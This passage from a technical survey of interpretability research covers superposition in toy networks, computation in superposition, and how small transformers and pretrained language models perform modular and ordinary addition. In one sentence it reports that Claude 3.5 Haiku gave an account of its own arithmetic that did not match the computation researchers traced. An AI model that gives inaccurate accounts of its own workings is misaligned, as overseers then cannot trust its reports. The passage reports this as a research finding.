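where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. The denominator adds up how strongly all the features, including feature $i$ itself, project onto its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. In a regular pentagon the squared projections add up to 2.5, so each feature scores 2/5.

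The scores clustered at a few such fractions instead of varying smoothly with sparsity. Besides pairs and pentagons, the researchers found triangles (2/3), tetrahedra (3/4) and square antiprisms (3/8). Several of these shapes also solve the physics problem of how mutually repelling charges settle on a sphere. Opposite pairs were the most stable arrangement and persisted over a wide range of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues thought that some of this structure looked "too elegant to be true" and that at least part of it was probably specific to the toy model.

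The model can also use superposition and still leave some features unrepresented. *Toy Models of Superposition* contains examples of this, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) treats it as a separate regime, partial representation, between no superposition and representation of every feature.

Overlapping directions add to the average error and also make these networks vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in the input. In a network without superposition, only feature 1 affects output 1. With superposition, many other features also affect it slightly, so slightly changing all of them at once can produce a large error. Elhage and colleagues built such attacks and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to conclude that superposition explains the similar weakness of real image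 classifiers, since there are other explanations for it.

### Polysemantic neurons in a toy network

The hidden layer of this model has no nonlinear function, so nothing favours individual neurons over other directions. Elhage and colleagues next added a ReLU to that layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each of the five most important had its own neuron. As features became rarer, some neurons in a network began to respond to several features, while others still responded to only one. Once features were active 4% of the time or less, each one activated a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, enough for each feature to have its own.

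This model reproduced the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, but its task was still only to restore the input, which does not require a ReLU in the hidden layer. Where possible, training bypassed the ReLU, for instance by setting biases high enough that the neurons were always active and behaved linearly.

### Absolute values with shared neurons

A network that computes absolute values cannot avoid its ReLUs. It also tests something stronger, namely whether circuits can overlap as well as stored features. The inputs now range from −1 to 1, and the network has separate input and output weights:

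$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_1 x), \qquad y' = \text{ReLU}(W_2 h + b), \qquad \text{target } y_i = |x_i| .$$

The obvious circuit uses two neurons per feature, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. With three features and six neurons, training found this solution.

The researchers then gave the network 100 features of decreasing importance and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if no neuron is shared. When features were active 30% of the time or more, every neuron served one feature. At 10%, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic. At 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic, but the network still approximated absolute values usefully. At intermediate frequencies, the neurons for the most important features tended to serve only one feature, while many others had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for several more.

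One recurring arrangement shows how two such circuits can share a neuron. Suppose a neuron has an input weight of 2 from feature $a$ and −1/2 from feature $b$, and output weights of 1/2 to $a$ and 2 to $b$. It handles positive values of $a$ and negative values of $b$:

- If $b = -0.4$, the neuron's activation is 0.2. It adds the correct 0.4 to output $b$ and an error of only 0.1 to output $a$.
- If $a = 0.5$, the activation is 1. The neuron adds the correct 0.5 to output $a$ but an error of 2 to output $b$.

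A second neuron corrects the large error. It is active when $a$ is positive, and its strong negative weight to output $b$ pushes the total below zero, so the final ReLU sets it to zero. Elhage and colleagues called this asymmetric superposition with inhibition. This pattern accounted for most of the unusual weights in the network they examined, though a few remained unexplained.

The experiment shows that trained neurons can carry out nonlinear operations for several features at once. But each output depends on only one input, so the network never has to combine features the way InceptionV1's car detector combines wheels and windows.

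### Many logical operations in few neurons

*Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, 2024) studies a task that does require combining features. The inputs are $m$ true-or-false features, and the network must make the AND of every pair available. With 1,000 inputs, there are 499,500 pairs. The straightforward solution gives each pair its own neuron, which computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$.

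Their construction needs far fewer neurons if only a few inputs are true at once. It has three parts:

1. Each neuron receives a randomly chosen small subset of the inputs, with a weight of 1 each.
2. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so it becomes active only when at least two of its inputs are true.
3. To read off the AND of inputs 1 and 2, a later component averages the neurons that are connected to both.

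If inputs 1 and 2 are the only true ones, every neuron in this average has an activation of 1, so the average is 1. If inputs 1 and 7 are true and 2 is false, the answer should be 0, but a neuron connected to 1, 2 and 7 is still active. If 20 neurons are connected to both 1 and 2, and only one of them is also connected to 7, the average is 0.05. Few neurons are connected to any particular set of three inputs, so these errors stay small.

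If the error tolerance and the maximum number of true inputs are fixed, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of $m$. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) developed the proofs and extended the method to inputs that are themselves in superposition. For such inputs, the number of neurons grows roughly with $\sqrt{m}$ in the paper's theorem, although its abstract gives the larger $m^{2/3}$. The paper also described layers that clean up accumulated errors, so that a network of width $d$ can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$ over many layers.

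The method saves neurons but not weights, because a later component needs a separate set of read-off weights for each pair it uses. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of such problems the number of parameters must grow somewhat faster than the number of features computed. *Circuits in Superposition* extends the theory from logical operations to whole small networks packed into a large one. It reached a similar conclusion, that the number of small networks that fit depends on their total parameter count, not their neuron count. Its authors later found mistakes in the mathematics but said that the main conclusions barely changed.

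These results concern what happens as networks become very large. A reader of the original post found that the formula for the probability of connecting an input to a neuron gives 2.12 for 100 inputs and 100 neurons, which is impossible. The reader estimated that the layer would need around 2,000 neurons for the numbers to be reasonable.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that the AND of every pair can be read off from a wide enough network with random weights, given suitable read-off weights. They took this as some evidence that real networks may use such computations. It also means that reading an AND from a layer does not show that training put it there.

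There is less evidence from trained networks. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks with a narrow hidden layer on the AND task and described the resulting circuits as dense. The construction, by contrast, connects each neuron to only a small share of the inputs. *Computation in Superposition*, an online post, studied networks that recognise valid pairs of first and last names, which also requires a kind of AND. It describes a hand-built network that solves the task in superposition and reports that a trained network partly used the same mechanism.

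### The dispute over compressed computation

In early 2025, Braun and colleagues published a toy model that seemed to be a clear example of a trained network computing more features than it had neurons. It had 50 ReLU neurons and appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs. The inputs ranged from −1 to 1, so a network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the others would have an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083, per feature. The trained model reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 features alike.

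Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is probably not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident in the design. The model represented its 100 inputs by random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. These directions were nearly but not exactly at right angles, so reading the inputs back out mixed them slightly. The task was therefore equivalent to learning

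$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ mixes a little of every other input into each target. A network can lower its loss by predicting part of $Mx$, without computing more than 50 ReLU functions.

Several tests supported this explanation. With $M$ set to zero, training never beat the loss of 0.083. As the researchers increased $M$ from zero, the loss fell almost in proportion. To check whether the mixing merely helped training find a good solution that would also work without it, they trained a network with the mixing and then continued training on the clean task. The loss immediately rose to 0.083 or above. They had not worked out the network's whole algorithm, but the model was clearly unsuitable as an example of computation in superposition.

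One of the critics, Stefan Heimersheim, later helped produce a version that probably does compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. In the forum version of the paper, they credit the idea to a comment by Lucius Bushnaq. Vaintrob and colleagues had suggested higher powers in 2024, because these come closer to requiring every error to be small.

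Suppose a network can either compute 50 of 100 features perfectly and miss the other 50 by 1 each, or miss all 100 by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 50 for the first option and 64 for the second, so training on squared error favours ignoring half the features. The fourth powers of the errors add up to 50 and about 41, so training on those favours handling all 100.

As expected, the network trained on squared errors learned half the features and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the errors, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried had the same effect.

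They could also explain most of how the network works. Each feature activates a set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codewords. A feature's input weights are about 0.34 for neurons in its codeword and slightly negative for the rest. The output weights roughly invert this code. To test this, the researchers took the activations produced by one feature and placed them on the codeword neurons of another. In every case, the strongest output was the second feature. Networks they built from hand-designed codes, with only three adjustable numbers, came within about 12% of the trained network's loss.

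This is much better evidence than the original model provided, and the random codewords in Hänni and colleagues' theory look very similar. The result depends heavily on the training objective, since the same network trained on the same data with squared error produced no superposition. Language models train on the negative logarithm of a probability, and this experiment does not show whether that loss would promote or suppress superposition.

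### What the toy models assume

In the main toy experiments, features are independent, rarely active and known in advance, and each is a single number. The theory of ANDs also assumes that every feature is either true or false. Several of these assumptions fail for real data and models. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same photographs, so their features aren't independent. Nobody has a list of a language model's features to check its directions against. A curve's orientation varies continuously, and one reader of the 2024 post guessed that most computations in language models are also closer to continuous than to true-or-false.

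Elhage and colleagues studied how a model represents features that are not independent. If two features always appeared together, the model tended to place them at right angles, where they do not interfere, or side by side if that wasn't possible. If they never appeared together, it tended to place them in opposite directions. When the model had room for only one of two features that appeared together, it stored their average direction and lost the difference between them. Superposition can therefore still occur when features are somewhat correlated, but an analyst can't assume that every direction in such a network corresponds to one original feature.

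### Evidence from language models

Sparsity is the assumption with the best support. Any particular person or topic is irrelevant to most tokens. Elhage and colleagues noted that language models contain information about people as obscure as some of the authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. The calculation for two features implies that sharing should help a great deal when information is this rare.

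Some observations fit the toy model's predictions. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. That layer may partly serve to distinguish different meanings of the same token, such as "die" in English and German, each of which is rare. Other neurons seem to have a clear meaning if researchers look only at their strongest activations, but they also respond weakly to unrelated things. The absolute-value network had similar neurons.

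This evidence is indirect, because neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition if the network's features don't line up with individual neurons. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites more specific evidence from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who perturbed the activations of large language models and saw signs that the models correct errors in particular features. According to Hänni and colleagues' theory, deep networks that compute in superposition would need some error correction of this kind.

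Removing superposition from a toy model is easy. A penalty on the total size of the hidden activations is enough, at the cost of a higher loss. Anthropic had tried something related in language models earlier in 2022 with Softmax Linear Units, an activation function that multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight within the layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x).$$

A large value reduces the weight of all the others, which discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons. More neurons became readable, but many still responded weakly to other things. Elhage and colleagues expected that eliminating superposition from a large model would considerably reduce its performance. They also described leaving the model as it is and searching for its overlapping directions after training, which researchers later did with sparse autoencoders.

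## Modular addition: one task, several networks, and the question of a shared solution

In the superposition experiments, researchers chose the features in advance. A network trained on modular addition develops its own features and algorithm, but the task is small enough for researchers to test every possible input. Several groups have trained networks on it and compared the results, making it one of the most closely studied tests of universality.

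Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The answer $c = a + b \bmod p$ is the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by $p$. If $p$ is 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs and 113 possible answers.

### Grokking

Researchers became interested in modular addition because of a puzzling result that Power and colleagues reported in 2022. Small transformers trained on problems of this kind often reached perfect accuracy on their training examples, failed on all others for a long time, and then abruptly learned to solve those too. They called this grokking. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), some researchers suspected that grokking occurred only in transformers, until others found it in different kinds of network.

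Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, set out to explain grokking by working out what a network trained on modular addition had learned. Their main model was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, 512 neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream. It received $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and gave its answer at the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

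The model had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data. Accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

### The trigonometric algorithm

The finished model places each number on a circle. For a frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/p$. The number $a$ then sits at the angle $wa$, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. Going past a full turn does no harm, because the answer wraps around in the same way. The algorithm has four steps:

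1. The embedding matrix turns $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$, at a few frequencies.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these together, which gives the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$
3. The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer $c$:
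$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$
4. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over all the frequencies.

The third step needs no multiplication by the network, since $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed numbers stored in the weights. The second step is harder, because a network mostly adds. Part of the solution lies in the attention heads. The equals sign attends almost entirely to $a$ and $b$, so if a head gives $a$ the weight $A$, it gives $b$ about $1 - A$. In all four heads, this weight itself varies as a wave of a single frequency. Leaving out the sine terms, $A = \tfrac12 + \alpha(\cos(wa) - \cos(wb))$ for some constant $\alpha$. Two of the heads also move mainly the sines and cosines of that same frequency. For the cosines, the output of such a head is

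$$A\cos(wa) + (1-A)\cos(wb) = \tfrac12\big(\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)\big) + \alpha\big(\cos(wa)-\cos(wb)\big)^2 .$$

Expanding the square gives the product $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$. These two heads cover only two of the model's five frequencies. In the other two heads, the waves in the attention weights cancel, so together these heads mainly strengthen the embeddings. The neurons presumably form the remaining products. A ReLU can approximate a product because a nonlinear function of a sum generally contains a product of the summed terms, just as $(x+y)^2$ contains $2xy$.

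### A worked example

Take $p = 5$, $a = 3$ and $b = 4$. The sum is 7, so the right answer is 2. With the single frequency $k = 1$, each number is 72 degrees further round the circle than the one before. The cosines and sines are −0.809 and −0.588 for 3, and 0.309 and −0.951 for 4. The product formulas give

$$\cos(w \cdot 7) = (-0.809)(0.309) - (-0.588)(-0.951) = -0.809,$$
$$\sin(w \cdot 7) = (-0.588)(0.309) + (-0.809)(-0.951) = 0.588 .$$

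This is the point at 144 degrees, where the number 2 sits. The scores for the five candidates are:

| Candidate $c$ | Angle of $a+b-c$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144° | −0.809 |
| 1 | 72° | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | 288° | 0.309 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 |

The right answer's score is 0.691 above the next highest. If the network used these scores directly as logits, softmax would give the answer 2 a probability of only 0.43. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises that probability to 0.998.

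### Why the network uses several frequencies

The same method works badly with 113 numbers on the circle. At the lowest frequency, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score $\cos(2\pi/113)$, or 0.9985, a difference of about 0.0015. To match the confidence of the scaled example, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 4,500, and weight decay penalises large weights.

Choosing a different frequency does not help, because it only rearranges the numbers on the circle. At frequency 14, for instance, the wrong answers closest to the right one on the circle are those that differ from it by 8, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113. They score 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answers score −0.990, so adding the two waves rules them out.

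The main model used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 places away, would score about 2.6. The margin would be about 2.4, compared with 0.0015 for a single frequency.

### How Nanda and colleagues tested the account

The embedding matrix contained significant waves at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the model used five of them. The weights from neurons to logits lay almost entirely along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. A sum of five terms of the form $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ explained 95% of the variation across more than 1.4 million logits.

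The researchers then replaced or removed parts of the computation:

| Change to the model | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas that use one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ terms in those formulas | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the ten directions between neurons and logits | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

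Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73. The model therefore cannot work without what the account describes. Deleting everything else slightly improved performance, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. This result is much better than Redwood's for the idealised induction head, but no single-frequency formula closely fits the remaining 79 neurons.

### What happens before the jump

Once the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training, using two measures. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the logits. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and computed the loss on the training pairs. Removing them should break answers that come from the trigonometric circuit but not memorised ones.

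Until epoch 1,400, the model memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall as the model gradually replaced memorised answers with computed ones. During this plateau, the model did better on the test pairs when the researchers deleted everything but the key frequencies, so the circuit already worked but the memorised parts were interfering with it. Test accuracy jumped in a third phase, which the researchers call cleanup, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

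The sudden change therefore has a different cause than in Singh and colleagues' induction experiments, where several parts of a circuit slowed one another's formation. The modular addition models never grokked without weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions. When they had enough training data, test and training loss fell together.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a related explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one that is more efficient under weight decay. The explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data.

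Researchers can calculate these measures only if they already know the finished algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come.

### Different frequencies in every run

Nanda and colleagues trained the same model four more times from other random starting weights. Each run produced the trigonometric algorithm, but with its own frequencies:

| Run | Key frequencies |
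|---|---|
| Main model | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Because 113 is prime, every frequency separates the answers equally well, so there is no reason to expect training to favor frequency 14 over 17.

Schiffman reached a similar result without assuming any trigonometry. He trained three two-layer transformers with $p = 53$ and extracted from each the small subspace of activations that the task depends on, the "core" of his earlier experiment with four-state sequences. He then fitted a linear map to how activations in this subspace change when the sum increases by 1. Before grokking, the map's eigenvalues were scattered. At grokking, they moved onto the unit circle, where the eigenvalues of a rotation lie. All three models had learned rotations, but they differed in which ones they used.

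The number of frequencies also depended on when he measured it. With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the number of rotations approached the maximum of 26. When he switched weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed small. Weight decay favours more rotations because it penalises the sum of squared weights. If one rotation supplies a margin of 1, its squared weight is 1, but if 26 rotations supply 1/26 each, their squared weights add up to 1/26. Describing the network as having a handful of frequencies may therefore be accurate for only one stage of training.

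By the same reasoning, grokking should come sooner when $p$ is larger, because the network can divide the computation among more equivalent rotations. This matched Schiffman's experiments, in which models with $p$ equal to 11, 13 or 17 had not grokked after 50,000 steps.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks can use different frequencies and still run the same algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the algorithm can differ too. They gave the name "clock" to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, and they found another in a transformer whose attention they had fixed to be uniform, so that it could no longer multiply.

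The pizza algorithm also starts with numbers on a circle, but then takes the average of the two points. The average lies inside the circle, at

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

All pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find out which line the point is nearest to, like finding the right slice of a pizza. To do this it must double the angle, because the formula contains half of $w(a+b)$. It can use the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$, and ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily. The final scores are

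$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor makes the answer less certain when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle. Three pairs in the example with $p = 5$ have the answer 2:

| Pair | Clock: lead over nearest rival | Pizza: lead over nearest rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.691 | 0.559 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.691 | 0.214 |

The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut the pizza model ($p = 59$) down to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles. The clock model reached 100%.

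One test for telling the two algorithms apart is whether the score of the right answer depends on $a - b$. It did in the pizza model. With a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this model's logits, and the clock formula about 75%. A second test relied on the pizza algorithm treating both inputs alike, which means the output should respond in the same way to a small change in either embedding. The two responses were 99% similar in the pizza model and 33% similar in the clock model.

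Zhong and colleagues also trained many transformers in which attention was partly uniform and partly free. As attention became freer, the solutions switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. The switch required freer attention in wider models.

Zhong and colleagues found that only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task passed their strict test for circular embeddings. With two to four layers, the share was 12% or less. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along lines or in complicated three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study.

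### Are they really two algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction. They looked at the inputs to the first layer of neurons, just before the ReLU. In both kinds of transformer, the input to a typical neuron was simply a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$:

$$\cos(wa + \phi_a) + \cos(wb + \phi_b).$$

They proved that the phases $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ determine the shape that a group of such neurons forms. If $\phi_a = \phi_b$ in every neuron, the points for all pairs $(a, b)$ fill a disc, as in the pizza. If the two phases vary independently, the points form a torus, the surface of a ring. These conditions rule out the clean circle that the clock requires at this stage.

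In hundreds of trained networks, the phases were nearly always close to equal in both kinds of transformer. The researchers also downloaded the clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published and found a disc in it. Only an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than their sum, produced a torus.

This is good evidence that the first steps are much more alike than the names suggest. However, Zhong and colleagues measured quite different behavior at the output in their two example models. The disagreement is mainly about where the multiplication takes place. In the clock, attention multiplies the waves before the neurons receive their input. If the neurons receive only a sum of two waves, the ReLU has to do the multiplication. Nanda and colleagues' analysis falls between the two, since only two of their heads formed products.

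### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Another example is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether networks solve all such tasks in the same way.

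Their proposed algorithm relies on representations, in a mathematical sense unrelated to the usual one in this field. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. The network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal and $c^{-1}$ is the inverse of $c$. For the right answer the three matrices cancel to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a plane and the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The trigonometric algorithm is therefore a special case, with one representation for each frequency.

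In a network trained on the rearrangements of five objects, two representations accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logits. One assigns each rearrangement the number 1 or −1, and the other, the standard representation, assigns it a 4 × 4 matrix. Removing the standard representation of the combined rearrangement from the neurons raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, well above the loss from random guessing.

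Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, using MLPs and transformers with four random starts each. Every network fitted their algorithm, but the networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. The researchers distinguished strong universality, in which all models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which models follow common principles but fill in the details somewhat arbitrarily. They concluded that their results supported the weak form and counted against the strong one.

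### The coset account

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, explains the same kind of network differently, using cosets, the equal-sized classes into which a group can be divided. In addition modulo 6, for example, {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets. The rearrangements of five objects also divide into five cosets, according to where the first object ends up.

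Such classes suggest another way to solve the task, without general matrix multiplication. To find where the combined rearrangement sends the first object, one follows that object through one rearrangement and then the other. Each such fact restricts the answer to one coset, and the answer is the element that all these cosets share.

A mathematical connection helps explain how careful researchers could find two algorithms in similar networks. A table of where each object goes is a matrix that represents the rearrangement, and apart from a constant, it contains exactly the same information as the standard representation. Removing the part of the activations that carries this information should therefore damage a network that uses either algorithm. The large effect of this ablation shows that the network needs the information, but not which algorithm it uses to combine it.

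### An attempt to unify the accounts

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all of these solutions share a strategy. They base their account on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder restricts the answer to a coset, and only one number below 91 lies in both.

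A prime such as 113 has no useful cosets of this kind, but a neuron can approximate one. At frequency 14, the numbers 0, 8, 16 and 24 are next to one another on the circle, so a neuron that responds strongly to one responds almost as strongly to the others. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and only the right answer belongs to a favoured group at every frequency, as in the earlier calculation with frequencies 14 and 35.

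The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of $p$, and measurements over a wide range of sizes matched this prediction. When the researchers replaced the neurons of MLPs and transformers with fitted waves, accuracy usually stayed at 100%, even in networks with up to four layers. For the composite modulus 66, networks were also more likely to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets.

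MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding are the one clear exception to the small number of frequencies, as they learn about $p/2$. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. They also note that they tested only modular addition and rely on Stander and colleagues for the link to rearrangements.

### Where the solutions agree

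How universal these circuits look depends on the level of description:

| What one compares | Result for separately trained networks |
|---|---|
| Frequencies or representations | They differ from run to run, in kind and in number |
| Input to the first layer of neurons | Mostly a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$; the resulting shape depends on the architecture |
| Final scores | Mostly waves in $a+b-c$, which in some networks weaken as $a$ and $b$ move apart |
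| Overall strategy | Combine several periodic clues, each of which narrows down the answer |

Agreement is best in the last row, but partly because an abstract description rules out less. McCracken and colleagues compare their strategy to a textbook search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. Two programs can use the same algorithm but share almost no code.

The abstract description is still useful. Someone examining a new network trained on this task knows to look for waves and can find their frequencies with a standard calculation. But to edit or disable the circuit, they have to work out the details of that particular network.

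### Bracket matching

Modular addition may also be an unusually favourable case, since its mathematics restricts the good solutions to a known family. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) studied a task that allows a wider range of good solutions. Their transformers learned to continue strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )". A programmer would keep a list of the open brackets and close the most recent one first, so an analyst might expect to find an attention head that attends to the last unclosed bracket.

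Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can solve the task with very different attention patterns, including ones that are almost random in a given layer. Trained models also varied widely, even when the researchers restricted the architecture. A model without a head that attends to the last open bracket may therefore be just as accurate as a model with one.

The same work also found that in good solutions, the effects of a matched pair of brackets inserted into a string must cancel, because the pair does not change which closing bracket must come next. This constraint applies to the whole computation and does not show up in any single attention pattern. The result counts against explanations based on one head or one matrix at a time. It does not rule out comparisons like Schiffman and McCracken's, which look for properties that every solution must have.

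### Addition in pretrained language models

Language models have to add ordinary numbers, where the answer does not wrap around. This still involves modular addition, because the last digit of a sum is the sum of the last digits modulo 10. In 36 + 59, for instance, 6 + 9 gives 15, so the answer ends in 5.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found waves in a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned on addition problems. Slow waves, mainly in the MLP layers, helped estimate the size of the answer, while faster waves, mainly in the attention layers, helped determine properties such as whether it was odd or even. A model of the same design that learned addition from scratch used only the slow waves and was less accurate. Giving an untrained model the pretrained embeddings before training it on addition fixed the low accuracy,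 which suggests that the fast waves come from learning about numbers in ordinary text.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined three pretrained models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They described the representation of a number as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line along which numbers increase with circles on which they repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. Interventions on the activations showed that the models use this structure when they add. They proposed that the models combine the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$, as in the clock algorithm, and then convert it into an answer.

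*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a rival account. It found that many individual neurons in several language models follow simple rules. One neuron may respond when the answer lies in a certain range, another when an input has a particular remainder. Each neuron raises the logits of the answers that fit its rule, and the combined increase is largest for the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models have no general algorithm for arithmetic. The heuristics were already the main source of correct answers early in training, and there was no sign of the later switch to another mechanism that occurs in grokking.

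The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A ReLU applied to a wave that repeats every 10 steps is positive for some last digits and zero for others. A researcher who studied that neuron alone would call it a rule about last digits, but might see a circle after studying all such neurons together. McCracken and colleagues similarly describe the small networks as many neurons that each narrow down the answer. The remaining disagreement is whether the rules in a language model are orderly enough to count as one algorithm.

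*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. It uses attribution graphs, which estimate how learned features influence one another on a single prompt. One path estimated the rough size of the sum. Another used a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to get the last digit, 5. Together, the two paths gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not match the computation they had traced.

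The small circuit's representation of numbers as waves is the part that reappears most clearly in language models. The small networks learned almost random sets of frequencies because all frequencies worked equally well, whereas language models tend to use periods that suit decimal notation. Language models also represent the size of a number, which modular addition never requires. Both kinds of network find the answer by combining several signals that each only partly determine it.

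The evidence is weakest for how the models get from the waves of $a$ and $b$ to the waves of $a+b$. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that the models use trigonometric identities for this step but did not find the exact mechanism. The last-digit feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks more like an entry in a memorised addition table. The clock and pizza accounts of the small networks also differ on this step.

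## Methods developed on small models

The search for waves in pretrained language models used the Fourier transform, a standard calculation that works on any list of numbers. Other methods are harder to apply to larger models because they may take too much computation or give an answer that nobody can check.

### Sparse autoencoders

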